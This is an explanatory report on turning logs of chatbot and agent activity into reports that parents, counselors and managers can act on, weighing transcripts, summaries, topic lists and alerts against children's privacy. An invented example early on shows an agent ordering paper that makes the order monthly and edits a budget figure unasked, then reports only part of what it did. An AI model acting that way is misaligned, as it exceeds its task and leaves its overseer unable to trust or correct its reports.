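# Making logs of AI activity usable by parents, managers and other non-expert overseers

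## Who reads AI logs, and for what

A log of AI activity is a stored record of what people said to an AI system and what the system did for them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT keep logs, and so do AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a browser or an email account. Engineers use logs to find faults, but the people who must act on a log's contents are often parents, school staff, managers or caseworkers. These are lay overseers, people who are responsible for someone else's use of AI, or for an AI agent, but have no technical training in AI. Making a log usable means turning it into something they can understand in the time they have and act on.

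### What a log holds

A transcript is the full text of a conversation as stored in the log. In an invented example, a 15-year-old pastes a chemistry worksheet into a chatbot at 9:40 on a Tuesday evening and asks for help balancing three equations. The chatbot works through them in about 400 words. The pupil asks it to go through the last one again more slowly, and it writes another 300 words. At 10:05 the pupil types "idk why im bothering, i wont be here for the exam". The chatbot asks what is going on. The pupil answers that the family is moving to Ohio in May, and pastes in the next worksheet.

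Anyone who reads to the end sees a child who is moving house. Anyone who sees only the 10:05 message, which is the one that a program looking for signs of distress would probably pick out, sees a possible suicide risk. (A child who did mean the worse thing might also change the subject a moment later, so even the whole transcript doesn't quite settle it.)

An action trace is the step-by-step record of what an AI agent did, such as pages opened, files changed and messages sent. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to reorder printer paper and tell the team:

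| Time | Action | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:02:11 | open page | office supplier, sign-in |
| 14:02:40 | search | "copy paper, case" |
| 14:03:05 | add to cart | 5 cases; delivery = monthly |
| 14:03:31 | read file | team budget 2026 |
| 14:04:02 | edit file | team budget 2026, "supplies", 900 to 1,150 |
| 14:04:20 | submit order | $212.40 |
| 14:04:47 | send email | all-staff list |

The agent then tells the manager that it has ordered five cases of paper and told the team. Both statements are true, but the manager does not learn that the order will repeat every month or that the agent raised a figure in the budget.

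A busy parent can realistically spend ten minutes a week reading AI logs, which is only enough time for a few chatbot replies. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about 2,400 words in ten minutes. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of 142,808 publicly shared conversations, the average chatbot reply is 1,115 tokens (the word fragments in which AI models process text). That is about 840 words at the usual rule of thumb of three quarters of an English word per token, so the parent could read fewer than three replies. People may well share their longer conversations, so this could overstate the problem. In WildChat, another collection, the average reply is 520 tokens, and the parent could read about six.

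United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives about 2.5 billion messages a day from over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. That is roughly 25 messages per user per week, and reading the replies would take about forty minutes at the shorter reply length. A counselor with thirty pupils who each used ChatGPT this much would need about twenty hours a week.

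The amount there is to read varies widely, though. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues) analyzes what 3,363 young people typed into chatbot apps between January and September 2025, in families that had installed a parental monitoring app called Aura. The median child used these apps on only four days in that period. On a day when a child used a given app, the median was six messages. A parent could read all nine months of a log like that in under an hour. But the mean was 44.5 messages and the maximum was 2,865. If replies are as long as WildChat's, 44 messages take over an hour to read. Adults' conversations are similarly skewed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) gives a median of three exchanges and a mean of 7.5 for the ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat.

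Reading logs in bulk fails mainly for heavy users, whose logs a parent would most want to understand. Maheux and colleagues found that children typed the most words on days involving violence, followed by sexual role-play, romantic role-play and emotional support. The most common theme was using the chatbot as a tool, for example for homework, which appeared on 62% of the days they coded. The families in the sample had chosen monitoring, and the children could type outside Aura's keyboard, so the counts may not carry over to other families.

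An overseer could save time by reading only the child's messages. A typical message in this study was about seven words long, so six of them take seconds to read. This weakens the argument that logs are too long to review. But the overseer would not see how the chatbot behaved, and would still be reading the more private half of the transcript.

With action traces, knowing which lines matter is harder than reading them all. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied coding agents working for real software developers and counted 355,942 actions in 5,475 logged sessions, about 65 per session. Most people could skim 65 lines in a few minutes. But only 0.3% of the actions matched a pattern for commands that cannot be undone, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and someone without training would have no way to recognize them.

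### Watching over a person, watching over an agent

Overseers use logs to watch over a person who uses an AI, or to watch over an AI that acts for someone. These two jobs are easy to confuse. Both turn a log into a report for a busy adult, and one product may serve both, but they fail in different ways.

When the log concerns a person, the most serious problem is privacy. The monitored person is the child, pupil, client or employee whose exchanges with an AI someone records and reports. That person may have typed things meant for no one else. The overseer can usually understand the words, and each further line shown takes away more of the monitored person's privacy. Monitoring can also defeat the overseer's own aim if people who know that others read their conversations stop saying anything worth knowing. One expert in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), a study of parents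 and child development experts, argued that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents.

An agent has no privacy to protect, although its log may contain other people's emails or records. The problem is comprehension, since an overseer can have every line of the log and still not understand what happened. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve people work with an agent that showed them its steps. The participants found the display wordy and repetitive, and they missed small errors that spoiled the result. All twelve worked at a large technology firm and already knew about agents, so I expect lay overseers to do worse.

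Most people read the agent's own closing message instead of the full log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that this message referred to about one action in eleven. A good account of 65 actions leaves most of them out, but it should include the monthly order and the budget figure. When many agents run at once, even the closing messages become numerous. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight at that scale as a problem of allocating attention, in which overseers must decide which agents to scrutinize at all.

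Because of these differences, it is safer to design a report on a person's AI use by starting with little information and justifying each addition. A report on an agent's actions should keep the full trace available, so the designer's task is to arrange it. One overseer may need both kinds of report, such as a parent whose teenager uses a chatbot for company and an agent for errands.

### The overseers and their decisions

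It helps to describe overseers by the decisions they can make, because a report is useful to them only if it is relevant to one of those decisions.

| Overseer | Watches over | Decisions open to them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | a child, and sometimes the child's agent | talk; restrict hours or features; call for help; do nothing |
| School counselor | pupils | talk; call the family or a crisis service; do nothing |
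| Manager | employees, and agents working for the team | talk; restrict access; correct the work; stop the agent; do nothing |
| Caseworker | clients, and agents that handle case files | talk; call for help; correct a record; stop the agent; do nothing |
| Guardian of an adult | the adult, and agents that shop or book for them | talk; restrict, within the guardian's legal powers; call for help; stop the agent; do nothing |

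Every row should include doing nothing as an option. It will often be the right decision, as with the pupil moving to Ohio, and a report should make it easy to reach.

Products shape these choices too. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent with a linked teen account can set quiet hours when the teen cannot use ChatGPT, switch off features such as voice or image generation, and stop the company's agent from visiting websites with its built-in browser, but cannot read the teen's conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a narrower role. An adult user names a friend, relative or caregiver, who must accept the invitation, and OpenAI may notify that person if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has no control over the account and can do little except get in touch with the user, so a short message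 may be enough for them, though it would not be enough for a parent deciding whether to restrict access.

### How many families this concerns

Among overseers, parents are the group with good survey figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 U.S. teens aged 13 to 17, and a parent of each, from September and October 2025. About three in ten teens used chatbots daily. The share of teens who said they had ever used chatbots was 57% for searching for information, 54% for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

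Some parents don't know that their teen uses chatbots. In Pew Research Center's full report of the same title (2026), 64% of teens said they use chatbots, while 51% of parents said that their teen does. Another 28% of parents were not sure, 18% said no, and 4% had not heard of chatbots. If every parent who said yes was right, about a quarter of the remaining parents had a teen who used them. Most of those parents may have been unsure rather than wrong, but they still had no reason to look for a report on that use.

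Fifty-four percent of parents said they ever talk with their teen about chatbots, and 42% said they do not. The share who talk was 56% in households earning $75,000 or more and 43% in those earning under $30,000. Emotional support was the only use on Pew's list that a majority of parents rejected: 58% were not OK with it and 18% were. So roughly one teen in eight has used chatbots for emotional support, and many of their parents have never raised the subject.

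The survey is more than a year old, and use has probably grown since. Vilcarino (2026), in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, describes a later survey in which the vast majority of young people used chatbots, many of them for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online.

### What makes a report actionable

A report is actionable if its reader can get from it, or through it, the answers to six questions:

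1. What happened? The answer should be in the reader's own terms: "the agent set up a monthly order" rather than "delivery = monthly".
2. When did it happen, and was it once or repeatedly?
3. How serious is it?
4. How sure is the system? A program's guess from one sentence deserves less weight than the judgment of a trained person who read the conversation.
5. What can the reader do now?
6. How can the reader check? For an agent this might be the order confirmation. For a child it might be a passage of the transcript, or simply a conversation at home.

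Participants in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* asked for much of this without being given such a list. They wanted to know what the chat was about, what the system had flagged, how often the behavior recurred, how high the risk was, and how to start talking about it. Parents wanted to hear about more kinds of events than the experts did, but both groups preferred context and guidance to raw transcripts.

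Readers also need to know how certain a report is and how to check it, because reports are sometimes wrong. OpenAI says its safety notifications to parents may include a brief description of the type of concern, information about any account deactivation, and support resources. Trained reviewers look at serious self-harm concerns before a notification goes out. Parents can thus learn roughly what happened and what to do, and can infer that the concern is serious because OpenAI sends notifications only in limited situations. But the listed contents do not include the time of the conversation or how sure the reviewers were, and OpenAI's support staff cannot supply the transcript. The parent can check only by asking the teen. Protecting the teen's privacy may justify this limit, but it leaves both parent and teen worse off when a notification is mistaken.

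An alert is a message sent to an overseer when something in the log meets a set condition. A false alarm is an alert about something that needed no action, and a miss is a case that needed action but produced no alert. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing action that produce an alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern a case needing action. A system can have high sensitivity but low positive predictive value, especially when the base rate is low, meaning that few of the people or agents being monitored need any action. This tends to cause alert fatigue, in which overseers stop paying attention after many false, repeated or useless alerts.

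Alerts are one form of report. A topic report lists the subjects discussed and leaves out the messages. A summary is a short prose account of the log, usually written by an AI model. A good summary is faithful, meaning that it says only what the log supports and leaves out nothing that would change the reader's decision. "The pupil said they would not be here for the exam" is accurate word for word but fails that standard, because it leaves out the mention of Ohio. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that parents differ in how closely they want to be involved and how much of the record they want to see, so no single form will suit them all.

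## Choosing how much of the record to show

A designer can give an overseer the full transcript, a summary, a topic report or only alerts. Each successive option takes less time to read and leaves the monitored person more privacy, but gives the overseer less context.

### One week in four forms

In a hypothetical example, a 14-year-old sends a chatbot 30 messages over four days. On Monday night she asks how to reply to a friend who spread her secret, and she tells the chatbot what the secret was. On Tuesday and Wednesday she gets help with a history essay. On Thursday at 11:50 p.m., still working on the essay, she types "can u make this para shorter, havent slept in 3 nights and cant think". The chatbot shortens the paragraph, adds a line about the value of rest and offers to shorten the next paragraph. She doesn't mention sleep again.

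If the chatbot's replies average 390 words, as they do in the WildChat collection, the transcript is about 11,900 words long and takes about 50 minutes to read. If her father reads it all, he can work out that the sleepless nights began on the day of the quarrel, which he couldn't learn from any single message. He can also see that the chatbot shortened her paragraphs but did not write them. But he will also have read a secret that had already been revealed once that week.

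A summary might read:

> She used the chatbot on four days. On Monday night she asked how to answer a friend who had told others her secret, and the chatbot suggested waiting a day before replying. From Tuesday to Thursday it helped her with a history essay by outlining the argument and shortening paragraphs she had written. At 11:50 p.m. on Thursday, she wrote that she had not slept for three nights. The chatbot suggested she rest, then went on with the essay.

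Those 81 words take about twenty seconds to read. The link between the quarrel and the lost sleep survives only because the summary gives the days. Sorted by subject, with the essay first and sleep under "health", it would probably disappear. The summary could also reveal less. "She asked for advice about a disagreement with a friend" would serve her father almost as well. (Unlike a transcript, a summary can also be wrong.)

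| Form | Reading time | What her father misses | What he learns about her | What he could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full transcript | 50 minutes | very little, if he finishes | everything she typed, including the secret | ask about sleep or the friend; judge the essay help; move the phone out of her room |
| Summary | 20 seconds | her tone and exact words | that a friend betrayed her trust; that she isn't sleeping | much the same, with less certainty |
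| Topic report: "school, relationships, health" | a few seconds | the quarrel, the three nights, the late hour | that she asks a chatbot about relationships and health | ask an open question |
| Alert only: "Your child wrote about not sleeping for several nights" | a few seconds | everything else | one remark | ask about sleep that evening |

The last row assumes that the system sends alerts about sleep. If the alert conditions cover only suicide and self-harm, her father gets no alert and cannot tell this week from one spent only on homework. The absence of an alert can also mislead parents about more serious problems. ChatGPT's notifications to parents follow an alert-only design, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without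 triggering a notification.

For a counselor with thirty such pupils, summaries would cut the week's reading from 25 hours to ten minutes. That is a strong argument for summaries. However, the length of the full transcripts protects the pupils, because nobody will read all thirty, and summaries would remove that protection.

### What parents ask for

Parents who choose for themselves mostly want a combination. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues had an AI model write 160 exchanges between children and a chatbot, then narrowed them to 12, partly by having four parents rate them. They showed these to 24 other parents of children aged 6 to 18 in 45-minute interviews. Each exchange was one question and one reply. In one, a child asks how to start a small fire in their room without getting caught, and the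 chatbot refuses.

Twenty of the 24 parents wanted alerts about flagged activity, 13 wanted to read full transcripts afterwards and 8 wanted summaries. At least nine must have wanted both alerts and transcripts. Parents often described transcripts and summaries as additions to alerts rather than as their first choice.

Parents wanted different things from the same exchange, but each tended to ask for the same few things every time. The child's age made more difference than the exchange did. Parents of younger children were more likely to want full transcripts, and parents of older ones leaned towards alerts. Personality also mattered, and one parent expected to monitor a younger son differently because he was a different sort of child. This suggests that a family could choose a format when it sets up the account and revisit the choice as the child grows, without writing rules for every topic.

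That inference is weakened, though, by how little the 12 exchanges varied in seriousness. The researchers had deliberately picked seemingly harmless exchanges on which the four parents disagreed, and none concerned suicide or self-harm. Parents might have asked for something different if the range had been wider.

In the interviews, 20 parents worried about what the child might intend, and 13 worried that the chatbot had missed the meaning behind the question. An alert that quotes only "havent slept in 3 nights" serves the first group. The second group would want to know that the chatbot answered with one line about rest and went back to the essay.

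Driscoll and colleagues used single exchanges because, in a small pilot, parents took three to five times as long to check longer conversations and raised largely the same concerns. But some problems show only over many turns, and the Thursday remark means more to someone who knows about Monday. The study also recorded what parents said they wanted, and a parent who asks for transcripts in an interview may well not open them in the third week. Of the 21 parents whose child had used a chatbot, 10 did not monitor that use at all, though some may have lacked the tools. The researchers interviewed no children, so the results leave out the views of the people whose messages the parents would read.

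### What parents overlook

A parent who has the full transcript may still miss what matters in it. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared how teenagers and parents write about AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, emotional support, role-play or romance. They collected 1,628 relevant Reddit posts from January 2023 to July 2026, with 1,489 from two forums for teenagers and only 139 from six forums for parents. They compared an AI model's choices with those of human coders on 100 posts, then used the model to sort the posts by theme.

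| Theme of the post | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues explain the pattern by what a parent can notice from outside the conversation. A teenager who talks to a chatbot until two in the morning is tired at breakfast, so parents raise dependence nearly as often as teenagers do. Sexual messages have no such visible effect, but they are easy to spot when a parent scans a log. A conversation about a quarrel with a friend is harder to notice because it has no visible effect and looks like any other conversation in the log. In the invented week, a father skimming 11,900 words for trouble would find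 nothing explicit and might scroll past Monday night.

Parents may also know that their children take comfort from chatbots but not write about it, because they tend to post on these forums when something has gone wrong and may not see this as a problem. Some of the parents' posts concern young children, so the two groups are not describing the same ages. The 5% figure is also based on only seven posts, in a category where agreement between the AI model and the human coders was only moderate. The gap over sexual content is too large for these problems to explain easily, but the claim that parents don't notice emotional support is less secure.

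Parents' accounts fit the idea that they act on what they can see. Of their posts, 39% described restricting access, 37% described supervision (mostly reading chat logs), and only 3% described using the AI together with the child. Changing the form of the logs won't help when a child deletes chats, as one parent knew a daughter was doing.

If parents do skim past emotional support, they can learn more from a short summary than from the complete record, because someone or something has already picked out the quarrel. But picking it out also exposes the conversations that teenagers seem to value most. A topic report is a reasonable compromise. A parent who sees "Relationships" on a list knows there is something to ask about, and the teenager can decide how much to say.

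### How far back to look

A single quarrel discussed with a chatbot is ordinary, and so is a single bad night. Whether either deserves attention depends largely on how often it happens, so the period a report covers matters as much as its form.

Yu, Mohi and colleagues found in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* that parents and professionals treat time differently. Eleven young people aged 13 to 21 had donated 253 of their conversations on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Some conversations took up to 40 minutes to read, so the researchers prepared eight excerpts. In the main study, 8 parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology each read up to four excerpts and commented aloud as they went. These interviews typically lasted two to three hours.

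Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk as soon as one worrying thing appeared, such as a mention of suicide or a flirtatious message. Experts looked for a pattern, asking whether self-harm came up again, whether time spent with the chatbot was growing, and whether the chatbot was replacing other people. But one expert wanted any mention of suicide reported, as it would be in a counseling session, while another would answer a passing mention with a hotline number and notify parents only if a pattern formed.

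Nobody knew what later happened to the young people in the excerpts, so the study cannot show who was right. But Yu and colleagues suggest that systems for detecting risk may need both approaches. The same applies to reports, because a weekly email would bring news of a suicide threat too late, while someone who sees only single events cannot recognize a pattern.

A weekly report that covers only the past seven days makes longer patterns hard to see. Suppose that once a week for five weeks, the girl mentions she isn't sleeping. Her father gets five reports, each with one mild remark, and has to remember the previous four to notice the repetition. A line such as "trouble sleeping: 1 day this week, and in 4 of the 5 weeks before" would show it to him in one report. The system would need to keep only the weekly counts, not the messages.

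A topic list becomes useless if it covers too long a period, because labeling errors accumulate. Suppose the software wrongly labels one message in fifty as "health", and the girl sends 30 messages a week. If the errors are independent, the chance that "health" appears on a weekly list by mistake is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Over eight weeks it is 1 − 0.98²⁴⁰, or about 99%. By then, a list that shows only whether a topic appeared would include almost every topic. Counts remain more useful, because the father can compare this week with her usual level.

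The median child in the Aura data used chatbot apps on four days in nine months, so at least 35 of 39 weekly reports would have been empty. For children who use chatbots this rarely, it makes more sense to send a report after a set number of days of use than every week.

### Current products

Meta introduced a topic report in April 2026 for parents who supervise a teenager's account on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* describes a tab showing the topics the teen has raised with Meta AI, the company's chatbot, in that app over the past week. A topic appears even if Meta AI refused to answer. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, the tab lists at most ten topics, from a set of sixteen. Parents don't see the teen's messages or the replies. The teen can see the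 same topics.

In the invented week, the essay would appear as School, Writing or Academics. The quarrel would almost certainly appear as Relationships, where Meta places an example about a friend whose siblings ignore him. The sleep remark belongs under Health and Well-being. But it is half of a message asking for a shorter paragraph, so software could easily file the whole message under Writing, and the father would then see no sign of the remark.

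If Health and Well-being does appear, Meta lists all its sub-topics (physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery), whichever one the teen raised. A father who has read the explanatory note learns nothing from the sub-topics, and one who hasn't could mistake three bad nights for a drug problem. Listing them all does protect teenagers' privacy, since a girl who asks about self-identity and a girl who asks about a quarrel produce the same entry.

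As Meta describes it, the list doesn't show how often a topic came up, on which days, or how serious it was, so it is a poor tool for noticing that something is wrong, but it works better for starting a conversation. Meta offers parents eleven questions, developed with the Cyberbullying Research Center, including one that asks what has been on the teen's mind about a topic from the list. It also suggests that parents look at the topics with their teen. A father who did so on Friday would have a fair chance of hearing about the quarrel, but he would hear about the sleep only if she brought it up.

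Character.AI's weekly email to parents shows even less of what was said. Waters (2025) reports in *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* that, at its launch in March 2025, the email gave a teen's average daily time on the platform, the characters they talked to most and the time spent with each. The teen starts the sharing by entering a parent's email address and has to make a request to end it, according to the company's Safety Center, as archived by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks platforms' policies.

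If Berkane and colleagues are right, parents are already more likely to notice how much time a child spends than anything else in the report, though an exact figure may settle an argument. Parents could learn more from the characters' names. A daughter who spends most of her hours with a character called "therapist" is probably not there for entertainment. The names matter less than they did, however, because since 25 November 2025 users under 18 have not been able to hold open-ended chats with the characters, though they can still make videos and stories with them, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Parents can still get reports on activity and time.

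Choosing a sparse report limits what a parent sees but not what the company keeps, which can be every word. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said that it hoped to complete a sale by early December, that its privacy policy still applied and that users could delete their accounts. But Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports a $10 million offer for a package that includes users' chats, on condition that a court allows the chats to be transferred without asking users again.

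Teachers have good reason to read full transcripts from tutoring software, because they need to see how a pupil reached an answer, but those transcripts may contain more than schoolwork. In the invented week, the girl made her most worrying remark while asking for help with a history essay. A teacher with access to the chat history would be able to read that remark too, and would take on any duty the school attaches to knowing about it.

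### A procedure for choosing

The following steps match the form of a report to the reader's situation. They are a reasoned proposal, and no study has tested them as a whole.

1. List the decisions that the reader could actually make, and find the least revealing form that supports each one. A topic report is enough to start a conversation. Restricting late-night use takes the times of use and no content. Judging whether a chatbot wrote an essay takes a summary, and probably the relevant passage as well. Calling for help takes an immediate alert with enough of the surrounding conversation to understand it.
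2. Adjust for age. A parent might sit beside a six-year-old and have transcripts available for a ten-year-old. For a 14-year-old, a topic report with alerts is a sensible starting point, and for a 17-year-old alerts may be enough. Driscoll and colleagues support the direction of this scale, but the exact ages are a matter of judgment. For an adult client or employee, the presumption should be that the overseer sees nothing without a specific reason.
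3. Weigh the stakes on both sides. A history of self-harm justifies more detail about self-harm, though not about friendships. Exposure can also do harm. Experts interviewed by Yu and colleagues warned that some parents would overreact or lack the skills to handle a sensitive subject.
4. Set the period. Send urgent events at once, and give everything else as counts that the reader can compare with earlier weeks.
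5. Decide in advance how the reader can get more detail and when that access ends. Driscoll and colleagues suggest beginning with an alert and a brief check-in with the child. If that isn't enough, the parent sees more for a while, the child knows about the change, and access returns to the minimum once the concern has passed.

For the girl in the example, the steps lead to a weekly list of topics with counts and times of use, alerts for signs of danger, and no routine access to transcripts. If the list has a topic for sleep problems, her father would read "trouble sleeping, 1 day, late evening" at the end of the week. That is enough for him to ask how she has been sleeping, and she can decide whether to tell him about the quarrel.

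## Setting limits that protect the monitored person

A weekly list of topics suits the 14-year-old who isn't sleeping partly because her father is a safe person to tell. But a 15-year-old boy might type to a chatbot at 1 a.m., "dad found out about me and sam. says i cant live here if its true. i just want to disappear". Software that screens for suicide risk would probably flag the last sentence. An alert to his father would go to the person the boy is afraid of, and if it quoted the message, it would confirm what his father only suspects. Sending no alert would leave a boy who may be suicidal alone with a chatbot.

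### Why someone should be able to look

Some dangers, such as suicidal thoughts, grooming and trafficking, are too much for a child to handle alone. In grooming and trafficking, the adult exploiting the child usually works hard to stop the child from telling anyone. In *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, Bryan and Lurye (2025) investigated Gaggle, a company whose software scans what pupils write on school devices and accounts. A counselor in Vancouver, Washington, told them that families often don't know a child is in trouble until the school calls. The former superintendent of another district in the state described a middle school pupil, possibly a trafficking victim, who knew that a staff member was reading and used the monitored account to ask for help.

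Some teenagers want more oversight than they get. *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards?* describes a survey of 519 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Depending on the area of life, such as phone use, health or money, between 5.5% and 25.8% thought their parents should monitor them more closely, and between 8.5% and 23.8% thought their parents should monitor them less. Those who wanted closer monitoring told their parents less and took more risks than those who wanted no change. The children who most need an adult's attention may therefore be the least likely to ask for it, which is a problem for anyone relying on children to speak up.

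Overseers also have legal duties. Schools must take reasonable care of their pupils, and teachers throughout the United States must report suspected child abuse. Jeff Patterson, chief executive of Gaggle, which sells monitoring software to schools, argues that a school will be held liable if a pupil makes a threat on its computers. Administrators worry about this too. But monitoring adds to a school's duties, because the school must act on what it learns.

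### Why the monitored person needs privacy

Teenagers learn to run their own lives partly by making mistakes that no adult sees. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 report on school monitoring for the research organization RAND, told Bryan and Lurye that constant surveillance would make it hard for children to develop a private life. Children's claim to independence grows stronger with age and covers ordinary embarrassment as well as serious secrets.

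People also need to be able to ask for help in confidence. When Zoe Reiland, a teenager in Owasso, Oklahoma, found out that her school used Gaggle, she stopped looking up anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. Other students may hold back too. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, six in ten students said they were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts online if they knew someone was monitoring them (cited in Burke, Triplett and colleagues, 2024, *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity*). This is a loss of safety as well as privacy, because a girl who won't ask about her period on a monitored device probably won't ask about an assault on it either.

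The danger may also come from the overseer. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) compared 20 parental-control apps from the Google Play Store with 20 that parents must install from elsewhere. The second group tended to hide themselves on the child's phone and had fewer safeguards against misuse. Half had no privacy policy, three sent sensitive data without encryption, and eight matched known technical signs of stalkerware, software for secretly spying on someone. A match does not mean that any particular parent is abusive, because such an app gives a frightened parent and a controlling one the same access. But Maier and colleagues note that after a U.S. criminal indictment in 2014, some spyware makers appear to have switched from advertising their products for catching "cheating partners" to advertising them for monitoring children and employees.

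A report could endanger the 15-year-old by revealing his sexuality to a parent. His case is invented, but similar ones have occurred. In Vancouver, Gaggle alerted the school to a gay teenager's online diary, which described struggles with homophobic parents. Bryan and Lurye found that alerts there had potentially outed at least six pupils to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted in 2023 to stop using the software, although most staff surveyed had found it helpful.

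Self-harm is about the best reason to send an alert, so even a narrow list of triggers would include it. In the Durham case, as the advocate described it, the harm came from what the family learned along the way. Narrowing the list would not have protected that student. The school would also have needed rules about what an alert may contain and who may receive it.

Less detailed reports can also expose the monitored person. A topic list that includes "sexual orientation" can reveal a child's sexuality to a hostile parent. Reports are safer if they never use sexuality or gender identity as a topic or an alert condition, and leave both out of summaries. They can still warn of exploitation. For example, "An adult may be pressuring your child for sexual pictures" gives a parent reason to act without mentioning the sex of either person.

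### What monitoring does to children

Before 2000, most studies measured parental monitoring by how much parents knew about their children's lives. In two samples of Swedish adolescents, the psychologists Margaret Kerr and Håkan Stattin found that this knowledge was more closely related to what children chose to tell their parents than to the parents' efforts to find out. If the same is true of children's chatbot use, a report that makes a child less willing to talk could leave the parent knowing less overall.

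Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, accept that finding. They object to an assumption that crept into later research, that monitoring can help only by giving parents information. They could find just three studies that tested it. The best of them, by Lippold and colleagues, followed 780 rural sixth-graders for about two and a half years. The calculation for substance use went like this:

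- One unit more monitoring went with 0.29 units more parental knowledge.
- One unit more knowledge went with 0.12 units less substance use, so the path through knowledge comes to 0.29 × 0.12, or about 0.035.
- A further link of 0.20 between monitoring and lower substance use did not pass through knowledge.
- Knowledge therefore accounted for 0.035 out of 0.235, or about 15%.

For delinquency the share was 34%. Across all three studies, wherever Aks and colleagues could calculate it, the share ranged from 6% to 34%.

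Monitoring may not account for all of the other 85%. Parents who keep track of a sixth-grader probably differ from other parents in many ways a survey doesn't capture. These studies also didn't test software that reads private conversations. Still, monitoring could plausibly work without informing anyone. *Theory for How Parental Monitoring Changes Youth Behavior* proposes nine mechanisms, some of which involve the teenager expecting punishment or the parent being able to steer the teenager away from bad company. Aks and colleagues give the example of a parent who turns on location sharing but never opens the app. The teenager may still avoid certain places.

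If that is right, a sparse report could deter misbehavior about as well as a full transcript, because the deterrence comes from knowing that someone might look. Unfortunately, that knowledge also made Zoe Reiland stop searching. A child who feels watched may avoid looking up how to buy vapes, but may also avoid asking how to stop using them, and a designer has no obvious way to get only the first effect.

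Questioning children has a poor record too. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing* summarizes a long-running study of Swedish adolescents, in which teenagers who volunteered information had fewer mental health problems and took fewer risks, and parents' rules seemed to help prevent crime. Parents' attempts to extract information had no similar benefit and could make things worse, especially for teenagers who were adventurous or got on badly with their parents. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* likewise cites several studies in which teenagers who told their parents more were later less delinquent. Teenagers with less to hide may find it easier to talk, which could explain part of the link. Still, on this evidence, a rule against using chatbots after 11 p.m. is a better first step than reading a teenager's chat logs.

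Children who review monitoring apps mostly dislike them. In *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues collected 736 reviews of 37 safety apps, posted by children aged 8 to 19 between 2012 and 2016. The children gave an average of 1.79 stars out of five, and 76% gave one star. The other reviewers, presumably parents, gave an average of 3.66. The children complained most often about restriction, followed by invasion of privacy, and some objected that their parents had installed an app instead of talking to them. About a fifth of the children's reviews were favorable, and some of those said the app had helped them control bad habits or feel safe. People with strong feelings write most reviews, so these children are not a fair sample of monitored children. Some of the resentment may also be about apps that don't work. *Protection or punishment?* (2021) cites an analysis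 of parents' and children's reviews that found conflict was more likely when an app failed to solve the safety problem.

*A Matter Of Control Or Safety?* (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2018), a separate survey of 215 parents and their teenagers, found that more parental control went with more online risks. Teenagers who had been victimized online were also more likely to have parents who monitored them. The simpler explanation is that many of those parents installed the app after something went wrong, though monitoring may also have made the teenagers less safe.

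None of this research measured how AI logs affect children. It supports caution about monitoring that a teenager experiences as interrogation, but it doesn't show how often a weekly topic report would keep a teenager from seeking help.

### What schools collect, and what leaked

Schools monitor children on a larger scale. For *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) searched U.S. public spending records and an index of educational software. They narrowed 169 candidates to 14 companies that monitor pupils and tie each alert to a named child, and read those companies' websites between February and June 2024.

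| What the company says it does | Companies, out of 14 |
| --- | --- |
| Monitors pupils' communications, such as email and documents | 12 |
| Monitors pupils around the clock, outside school as well | 12 |
| Uses AI to flag activity | 10 |
| Has people review what the software flags | 6 |
| Responds to crises with its own staff, who may call the police | 2 |

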